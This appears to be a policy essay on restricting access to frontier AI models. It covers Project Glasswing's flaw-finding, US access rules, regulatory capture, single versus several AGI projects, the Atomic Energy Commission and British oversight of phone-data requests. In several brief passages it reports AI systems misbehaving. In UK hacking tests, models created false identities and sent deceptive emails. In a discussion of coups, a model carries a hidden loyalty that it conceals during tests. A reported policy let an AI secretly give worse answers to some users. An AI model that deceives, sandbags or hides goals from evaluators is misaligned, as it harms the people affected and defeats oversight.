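The best evidence of a benefit comes from Glasswing's first weeks, before the government was approving anyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

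Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, then checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and 1,094 (about 62%) were serious.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. The number was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public.

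The numbers hadn't improved much when Garrity checked them almost five months after the launch. Anthropic's count of findings had risen to 26,153, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The company's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. The model also appears to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among flaws in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

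Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The figure of 202 probably understates what Glasswing achieved, because it seems to cover only the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned and not the software that partners repaired themselves. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, but there is no independent count of the partners' repairs. Schneier, a well-known security expert, objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* to having to take the company's word for so much. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

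Outside researchers partly agree with him. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Mozilla's results point to a large gain, but the company may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already widely available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

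If Epoch AI is right, there was a good case for restricting Mythos Preview, because attackers need to exploit flaws and defenders mostly need to find and fix them. Defenders without access would have lost less than the publicity suggested, and some of Glasswing's discoveries would not have depended on exclusive access to the strongest model.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start without a mandate. The government then blocked their access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The harm was probably modest, since the ban did not cover Mythos Preview, but two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead over open-weight competitors.

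The slow repairs suggest that Gold Eagle's official task is more useful than the one CNBC reported. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and duplicate reports will become more common as more companies scan the same code. A shared list of known flaws would save maintainers some of the work of handling duplicates, however many operators there are. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

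### The argument over secrecy

More than 25 organisations wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and progressive ones such as Public Citizen, which rarely agree about technology policy. They argued that the government has a duty to share how it reviews models, and that secrecy helps the largest developers, who had seen the rules when most smaller ones hadn't. Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it.

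The administration hasn't publicly explained the secrecy, but The Next Web plausibly suggests that publishing what officials test for would show an adversary what they don't test for. This is a good reason to keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret, but a weak one for hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes or how a hospital can apply, since none of that would help a hacker.

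Officials have a better case for discretion. They acted within days of Fable 5's release, whereas Congress might take years to write a law, and detailed rules could be out of date before anyone applied them. Later tests partly supported their caution about the two models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, as Nolan reported. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. However, the institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the results don't show how they would behave for ordinary customers.

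Officials' discretion made the rules hard to predict. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, a former adviser to President Biden, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the administration had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts it now needed.

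Critics with quite different politics think the government has in effect created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation reached that view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress did so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* after the framework was complete. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expects the system to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. The comparison with licensing is a little generous, because developers in 2026 faced restrictions without a licensed company's normal protections of knowing the conditions and being able to challenge a refusal.

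### The federal testing centre

The government already had a body that could have supplied some of the missing expertise. By May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center is very small for the job, with roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year.

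In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Some wanted to move it to the NSA, but others told CNN that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work, KEYT reported.

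The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

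Closer contact could be innocent, since the people deciding about access need to know what the tests found. But informal reporting leaves few records, and staff may find it harder to deliver results the White House won't like. When the centre published its findings, outside researchers could at least compare them with the government's decisions.

### The position in early December 2026

The administration has moved further towards voluntary arrangements since the summer. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, connects the announcement with the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed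 the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

Companies again run the visible part of access control. Anthropic sells its newest Fable model to the public, and both it and OpenAI keep their own lists of approved users for security work. It isn't public how much officials still influence those lists. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed open questions about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

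Congress hasn't replaced the arrangement with a law. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian-led federal body oversee the strongest models.

The next decisions may come from a White House task force that adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who co-leads those advisers, has warned that the United States will lose the AI race if it restricts itself with rules that other countries ignore.

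## When does one operator concentrate power or become captured?

People objected to the access rules of 2026 for two reasons. Some worried that a few officials could cut any company off from the best models, which would concentrate power. Others worried that the largest developers were helping to write the rules, which could lead to capture. A mandate could cause either problem without the other, and fixing one can make the other worse.

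### Power without capture, and capture without power

An honest operator can still have too much power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could turn cruel at any time without anyone's permission. A hospital that depends on one operator for scans is in a much milder version of this position. Even if the operator has approved every request so far, the hospital has a reason not to annoy it and may keep quiet about a badly run scan.

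Capture, by contrast, can happen to a body with little power. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. When salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses to stop. The board couldn't order them to stop itself; it could only ask a court to. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board, because people active in the market controlled it and the state didn't actively supervise them.

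Moving a flaw-finding operator into a ministry would keep security firms from running it, but would give the ministry more power. Dividing the work among five companies would leave each with less power, but all five might want seats on the committee that writes the rules.

### How an operator steers its overseer

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to an existing company and cost each customer only a dollar, so the company lobbies for it and the customers barely notice. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new trunk airlines to start since its creation in 1938.

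A sole operator has more reason to lobby than any one of several licensed operators. If weaker inspections would save the industry $10 million and a campaign for them would cost $3 million, each of five equal operators would gain only $2 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. They could share the cost through a trade association, but they would first have to agree to do so. A sole operator would gain the full $10 million, and it would have no competitors with a reason to point out the problems to the regulator.

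An operator can influence its overseer without lobbying if the overseer depends on it for expertise. An auditor needs staff who understand the model, and under a mandate they could only have run it lawfully at the operator. Many of them will also hope to work there next. An auditor that can't design its own tests will probably borrow the operator's and miss whatever the operator missed. With several licensed operators, it could at least hire people from one to inspect another.

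Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture too readily. They want evidence of what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. For example, if a regulator stops requiring the operator to log refusals, the operator benefits, but the regulator may have found the entries useless. An investigator would have to show that the entries had been helping to catch impostors and that the operator had pressed for the change.

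The case of Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, only partly meets this demanding standard. Jazz Pharmaceuticals profited from its patents on the drug's distribution system, but it exploited the FDA's rules more than it changed the agency's views.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good. A weakly captured operator might favour large customers but still keep ransomware gangs out, so abolishing it could do more harm than good.

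### How ministers and favoured users steer the operator

The government of the day can steer an operator through appointments, its budget or a threat to end its exclusive role. A minister might informally ask the operator to delay a scan for a newspaper that is investigating the government, and the operator can find a technical reason for the delay. Carpenter and Moss use "capture" only for the influence of industry, but a government that does this is also steering a public body away from its purpose.

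Having several operators makes this harder, because the minister has to persuade all of them and any one might tell a journalist. The protection is partial, though. Anthropic and OpenAI were separate companies in June 2026, and the government still restricted both within a few weeks. Operators that need a licence from the same ministry may all be afraid to refuse the ministry.

Users who already have access may want to keep others out, because access is worth most while their competitors lack it. If only one of two firms that test hospital software can use the best model for finding flaws, it will win most of the contracts, so it has a reason to warn the operator that the other firm is careless. The warning may be true, which makes this kind of capture hard to recognise. An auditor could check whether the operator refuses competitors of existing users more often than it refuses similar applicants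 who don't compete with them.

The operator may defer to its existing users because it hears from them most. They answer its surveys, sit on its committees and praise it at public hearings, while the firms it refused have usually stopped dealing with it.

### Would one Western AGI project be too powerful?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares in detail what would happen if the United States and its allies centralised the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one project rather than several. Centralising development goes further than a mandate has to, because a mandate could restrict the use of a dangerous model and still let several companies develop models. The paper's arguments about power and security apply to both policies, but its argument about racing applies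 mainly to development.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skip safety work. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and a government could instead regulate several companies to slow them down. Competition also encourages companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

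The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and a country that is a year ahead can pause for six months before a dangerous step and still be ahead. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

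A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it would be a more attractive target, and attacks might start before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings for spies to target. Forethought expects centralising to do more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

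Forethought is more confident that power would become concentrated. A single project would have more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. With no competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models widely, which would leave everyone else weaker. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president has limited time and would give one project more of it than any of five.

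Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. The project might be able to abandon these safeguards once it was powerful enough, though, and Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably prevent this. Competing companies, by contrast, have to keep selling good products to survive.

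Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. It calls its analysis a rough research note and warns readers against being confident in either direction. The conclusion could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if governments can't regulate several companies well, or if China wouldn't speed up much in response. The balance would also change if the danger of losing control of AI is much greater than the note's estimate, which puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%.

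Forethought doubts that rising costs make a single project inevitable, a belief that leads some people to favour planning for one. If a leading model costs $5 billion to develop and the market is worth $12 billion, two companies could each develop one, split the market and make $1 billion in profit. Rising costs therefore favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one.

Chinese open-weight models have since come within a few months of the best public American ones. This makes a Western monopoly look less powerful than it did in 2024, as long as people can legally use the alternatives. But this comparison covers only released models. A project that kept its best model private could have a much longer lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

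### Coups and dangerous gambles

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group that controls advanced AI could seize a country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, analysts and hackers, the plotters would need far fewer people.

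Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide during tests and might pass on to later models that it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking, planning and weapons design, for themselves while everyone else used weaker models.

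A single project would make exclusive access easier to keep, since no competitor would be selling something similar. Fewer experts outside the project would also be able to find a secret loyalty. This argument is weaker for an operator that only scans software for flaws. Its list of unpatched systems could help plotters cut off communications, but they would still need people, or much more general AI, to run the country afterwards.

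The best reply is that each additional project adds risk. If each has a 5% chance of building an AI system that escapes human control, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does so is about 14% with three projects and 26% with six. Competition could also make each project more careless. If it raised the risk per project from 5% to 7%, the total risk from three projects would be almost 20%. This differs from the unilateralist's curse because the total risk grows even if the projects all agree about the risk and judge it correctly.

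Theft works similarly, even if thieves have to divide their efforts. If they had a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project but only a 33% chance against each of three, they would still have about a 70% chance of stealing from at least one.

People who favour having several projects answer that more attempts also mean more chances of success. One careful company might find a way to make AI systems reliable and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments make everyone stop. The argument depends mainly on whether a safe AI system could protect people from a dangerous one. One good project could protect everybody if defence is easy, but one bad project could cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier, as it may be with engineered diseases.

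Having several rival companies helps prevent a coup only if the rivals could discover the plot and stop it in time. With six companies, any of six chief executives might plant a secret loyalty in their company's AI systems, and fierce competition gives each an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal it. Anyone planning a coup would also have to trust AI systems with enormous power, and a system with its own goals might keep that power. Concentration could therefore make both a coup and a loss of human control over AI more likely.

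One can reasonably accept much of both arguments and prefer two or three projects to either one or six. Alternatively, several companies could develop models but need one body's approval before each major training run. That would limit the number of risky runs without giving one organisation sole use of the results, although the approving body would itself be very powerful.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

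The United States has tried something close to a mandate before. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave nearly complete control of nuclear technology to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. All plutonium and enriched uranium in the country belonged to the commission. Researchers and doctors could apply for small amounts, and the commission had to take the material back from anyone who didn't use it as they had described. Private contractors could run its plants, but only under frequent inspection.

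The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly was very productive. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), the commission took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947, built up a nuclear arsenal and tested the first thermonuclear device in 1952. Its national laboratories also supplied radioactive materials for medicine, and one of its experimental reactors produced a token amount of electricity in 1951.

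But it couldn't keep the technology exclusive. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the act. In 1953, American companies told Congress that secrecy was preventing them from developing nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that officials also feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954, mostly to keep the country's lead. A government that gave one AI operator exclusive control could face the same pressure as soon as a foreign competitor caught up.

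The AEC's power also affected scientists who disagreed with it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired a committee that advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the AEC refused to restore his security clearance, citing defects of character and contacts with communists. Because the government controlled all secret nuclear work, he couldn't do the same work elsewhere. In 2022 the US Energy Department annulled the decision, saying the AEC had broken its own rules.

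After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over the regulation, conclude that these jobs were incompatible. The problem appeared as early as January 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers thought they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely.

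The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor, and offered to show it to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC's work only if the committee kept it confidential. In June, while the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The commissioners approved a conditional construction permit on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they wouldn't ordinarily approve a permit before settling the safety questions, but he feared that waiting would delay a very important programme.

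The congressional committee overseeing the AEC was furious, but it was also pressing the agency to develop nuclear power faster, the same goal that was distorting the agency's judgement about safety. The committee's staff considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. Congress did make the safety advisers' reports on licensing public in 1957. The AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate director in 1961 and moved them to another building in 1963, but according to Buck the director still reported to the same commissioners.

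That separation didn't solve the problem. In the 1960s the AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type it wanted to develop. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work, because about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test equipment was very different from a real reactor, so the results were only a warning. But the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee, partly because it feared for the new reactor's funding.

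The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is better described as having a conflict of interest than as captured. Its judgement suffered mainly because it badly wanted the reactors to succeed. Congress had told it to promote nuclear power, and in the 1950s it was urging hesitant companies to build reactors. But it could also be strict. By the late 1960s those companies were complaining bitterly about slow licensing, and in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100.

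By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 helped them, because President Nixon wanted a new agency that could license plants faster. Congress split the AEC into a regulator and a research agency. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

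An independent regulator still needed good information. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Walker and Wellock note that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The United States had many licensed operators by then, but the regulator created an office to review data from every plant, something like a shared log, only after the accident.

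### The "Chokepoint State"

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the government can use control of access to reward allies, punish opponents and set rules. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had already described how some states gain power by controlling crucial points in financial and information networks. The article extends this idea to the second Trump administration's domestic policy, such as its offer to give universities favoured access to federal money if they accepted new obligations.

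On this view, Executive Order 14409 could turn access to AI models into another chokepoint. The order doesn't define a "trusted partner", and it names only AI developers as the government's collaborators in designing the framework. The article explains that leading companies might volunteer because they have bet billions of dollars on AI and want protection from threats to their position, and because working with the government lets them borrow its authority. Lawyers at A&O Shearman, a large law firm, soon advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

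The article, published in June 2026, acknowledged that the order might come to nothing. Later events partly supported it. The largest developers saw the rules before most smaller ones did, but the harshest measure fell on Anthropic, one of the leading companies. That measure is hard to describe as entrenching the leaders. Officials may have been punishing an opponent, or they may have been worried about safety. So far, the evidence that officials had a lot of discretion is stronger than the evidence that they used it to protect the leading companies permanently.

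In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that a few private companies now decide who can work with the best AI and what research they can do. Universities can't build their own leading models because training one costs billions of dollars. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy under which its AI could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, then reversed it after researchers protested. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

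This weakens the case against a public operator, because the alternative also has gatekeepers. A public body also answers to more people, at least in principle. Legislators can question its director, courts can review its decisions and voters can replace the government. A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, and an applicant the company refuses usually has no right to an explanation.

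In 2026, though, officials explained their choices even less than Anthropic had. Researchers could also put pressure on Anthropic because they could take their work to a competitor. A mandate would remove that option, so the operator would have to be much more accountable than a company just to leave users no worse off. Konwinski would prefer to add an option by creating a large research centre, funded with public and private money, where scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a leading company.

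### Which warning signs can outsiders check?

Several conditions make these dangers more or less likely, and outsiders can check most of them without knowing anybody's motives. The table applies these conditions to three of the cases.

| Condition | AEC, 1946 to 1954 | Massachusetts face searches | US model access, late June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful substitutes | None for making bomb material | Two other public bodies, though police didn't use them | Older models and open-weight models |
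| Criteria for access | Partly public | Public | Mostly secret |
| Operator's stake | It built weapons itself | It investigates crimes itself | Developers earn money from access |
| Ease of exit | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Generality | Weapons, energy and medicine | One narrow task | Almost any work with text or code |

Substitutes limit an operator's power more reliably than its promises do. If a hospital can lawfully get 90% of the benefit from another model, the operator can't demand much in return for the remaining 10%. The gap between the operator's model and the best lawful alternative matters more than the number of competing companies, and a regulator could measure it by giving both models the same scan. Substitutes also make capture easier to notice, because users whom the operator refused can show what it could have done for them. But they give the operator a reason to lobby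 for a ban on its competitors. If it starts to describe every alternative as dangerous, the regulator should ask for evidence.

Secret criteria increase the risk that an operator will concentrate power and the risk that it will be captured. The operator can refuse people without explaining why, and people who have never read the rules cannot prove a change in them to Carpenter and Moss's standard. Some secrecy is reasonable, but an outsider can ask whether refused applicants get a written reason and whether anyone independent has seen the complete rules.

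Capture depends most on what the operator stands to gain or lose. An operator paid per scan has a reason to approve too many, while one that would lose its budget after a single scandal has a reason to approve too few. The stake need not be financial. The AEC's leaders had publicly tied their reputations to nuclear power, so a failed safety test threatened their own standing. One warning sign is that the people who announce the operator's successes also decide which failures to publish.

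The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike how an organisation behaves can either leave or complain. Under a mandate, users can only complain, and staff who complain risk losing the only lawful job in their field. The government needs to be able to replace the operator, so outsiders should check whether another organisation could take over within a few months.

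How much power a single operator gains depends mostly on how general the capability is. When the University of Mississippi had the only lawful supply of research cannabis, it could delay the work of a few hundred researchers, but this gave it no control over businesses or the press. An operator with a mandate over hacking could have much wider power. If developers can't separate a model's skill at finding security flaws from its general coding skill, the operator would also control the best tool for writing ordinary software, and every company that wanted to use it would need the operator's permission.

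## Which safeguards keep a single operator answerable?

British police normally need permission from an independent office to find out who uses a phone number. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) received 329,098 applications for such data in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO is close to a single authoriser and also inspects, though it isn't a single accountable operator, because phone companies hold and retrieve the data. Its figures show how several safeguards work on a large scale.

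### Following a request for phone records

Communications data covers who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Suppose a detective finds a phone number in a burglar's car and wants to know whose it is. Under the Home Office's *Communications data code of practice*, the detective must explain why the data is necessary and the intrusion proportionate, and must mention anything that weakens the case.

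*Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 76* (2016) requires the application to go to the force's single point of contact, a trained specialist who is normally someone other than the applicant. The specialist checks it for legal and factual errors and can advise on a better way to get the data. Local councils, which rarely need phone data, must all use one shared team of specialists, hosted by Tameside council near Manchester.

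An authorising officer at IPCO then decides, within six working hours for urgent requests and six working days for routine ones. If the officer approves, the specialist sends the request to the phone company, which can check the specialist's credentials before releasing the data. The permission lasts at most a month. The force keeps the records, and IPCO's inspectors examine them later. Anyone in a public authority who knowingly or recklessly obtains the data without lawful authority commits a crime.

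| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications to IPCO | 226,383 | 270,842 | 329,098 |
| Authorised | 199,482 | 245,125 | 291,345 |
| Returned for more work | 23,596 | 21,529 | 29,129 |
| Rejected | 244 | 100 | 65 |
| Reportable errors, including phone companies' | 1,005 | 1,032 | 1,730 |

In 2024, IPCO rejected about one application in 4,900 and sent back 9% for more work, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary. The returns suggest that IPCO does more than rubber-stamp applications, despite the low rejection rate. Its tables don't show how many of the returned applications later succeeded, so it is hard to know how often IPCO permanently stops a bad request.

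The errors amounted to 0.5% of authorisations. Most were slips, such as a wrong digit in a phone number, but in 294 cases somebody obtained data without authority under the act. IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors, in which police trying to protect someone in a crisis went to the wrong address. It decided none had caused enough harm to require telling the people affected.

Some requests bypass IPCO. If a life is in danger, a senior officer in the force can approve the request, and that approval expires after three days. iPLEDGE had no rules for such a bypass written in advance when its website failed. Intelligence agencies can also approve their own national security requests. Public authorities reported 345,567 authorisations in all, about 54,000 more than IPCO's own system recorded. The two counts come from different records, so the gap only roughly indicates how many requests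 bypassed IPCO.

### Separate the jobs

Separating the operator, authoriser and auditor stops a body from approving and checking its own work. The British system also protects against misuse by leaving the data with phone companies, so a dishonest detective needs a company's help to get it. A sole AI operator with the model on its own machines could misuse it without anyone else's help. A mandate could fix this by having a separate company host the machines and refuse any job that lacks a permit from the authoriser.

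Separate bodies may not cost very much. IPCO's budget for 2025/26, which also pays for its inspections and its work on surveillance warrants, is £15.31 million, or less than £50 for each application it received in 2024. Checking whether a bank owns a piece of software would take longer than checking a request for phone data, so an AI authoriser would probably cost more per request.

Britain has weakened the separation between approval and inspection to save money. Until March 2024, one office authorised requests for communications data and another inspected how public authorities used them. The two then merged under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. His office said the merger would make administration more efficient and keep the two functions independent. The merger probably saves money, but an inspector who thinks a colleague approved a bad request now has to raise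 it inside the same organisation.

The auditor also depends on the government it inspects. The Home Secretary, whose department oversees the police, cut IPCO's budget by about 4% for 2025/26, although applications had risen by 9% in 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

Besides money, an auditor needs a legal right to see documents, because it might never get them if it relied on goodwill. In November 2023, inspectors from Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office noticed that applications for some overseas operations cited documents they hadn't seen. Officials refused to provide them, and on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary refused too. No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, then made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure,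 and the new Foreign Secretary released the documents in September.

Even a strong auditor can't stop the government from changing the rules. Leveson concluded that the intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ had failed to take account of a paragraph in the code when they arranged for companies to hand over data voluntarily. The government left that paragraph out of the next code, which took effect in June 2025. Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling this capture, because Leveson accepted that applying the paragraph strictly would be unworkable.

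### Keep a log the operator can't alter

A log protects against an operator that changes its records after something goes wrong. One method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes completely if anyone alters the input. If the operator sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour, it can't later rewrite March's entries without changing every fingerprint since. This takes very little computation.

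The web already has a shared log of this kind. Dozens of companies issue the digital certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Google's Chrome browser rejects new certificates unless their issuers have entered them in public logs that nobody can edit without detection. In 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Staff at Symantec, a security company, had issued it as a test. The logs work because an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. A log of AI scans would need a similar rule, with the host refusing to run any job that isn't in the log. However, only the auditor could read the full entries, since they would name the clients.

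The fingerprints can't show that an entry was true or that the operator recorded everything, so the auditor needs a second set of records. In 2022 and 2023, contractors for Britain's housing ministry used covert informants without authorisation while investigating unsafe cladding. The ministry had kept very little information about what they did, so IPCO had to get the details from the contractors' records. For an AI operator, the second set could be the host's count of computing time and the receipts that customers keep.

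More checking usually means more recorded errors. MI5's errors with large sets of personal data rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024, after it improved its audits of how staff used them. Most were typing mistakes. A regulator that punished the operator for every reported error would encourage it to check less.

### Publish the criteria and the refusals

Published criteria make favouritism easier to notice, because a refused applicant can compare the decision with the rule. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation complained that not even the US administration seemed to know what a company had to do before releasing a model as strong as Mythos. Unwritten rules probably won't be consistent, though secret written rules, like those in the August framework, can be.

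The British code sets out what an application must contain, and IPCO publishes its reasons for sending applications back. Publishing has few drawbacks, but it helps dishonest applicants learn what to write, so an AI operator should keep its fraud checks secret.

A count of refusals, such as IPCO's 65 rejections, is easy to misread. An AI operator should also publish how many applications it returned, how many the applicants withdrew, how long decisions took and what finally happened to each group. Otherwise it could keep its refusal rate low by asking unwelcome applicants for more and more paperwork until they gave up.

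Published figures can also be wrong. On its *Correspondence* page, IPCO admitted that a 2025 chart had significantly undercounted applications, and in its annual report it corrected possible double-counting in the figures for 2022 and 2023. An auditor should be able to recalculate the totals from the log.

### Give refused applicants a deadline

A right of appeal lets applicants challenge a wrong refusal, and a deadline stops the operator from putting off a decision indefinitely. In Britain, a police force whose request the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has refused can drop it, rewrite it or, if a senior officer agrees, ask IPCO to review the same request again. Requiring a senior officer's agreement discourages pointless appeals, but IPCO still reviews its own decision. A hospital that depended on a sole AI operator would need an independent panel to hear its appeals.

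IPCO's time limits have no legal force, and IPCO has said it might lengthen them if its funding falls. A stricter deadline needs a consequence, and sending late cases to the appeal panel at the operator's expense would be better than approving or refusing them all. Blanket approval would be dangerous because attackers could flood the operator with applications and wait, while refusing every late request would reward delay.

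A fast route for urgent cases also attracts requests that aren't urgent. The share of British requests marked urgent more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%, and this increase slowed down routine requests. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18% by November.

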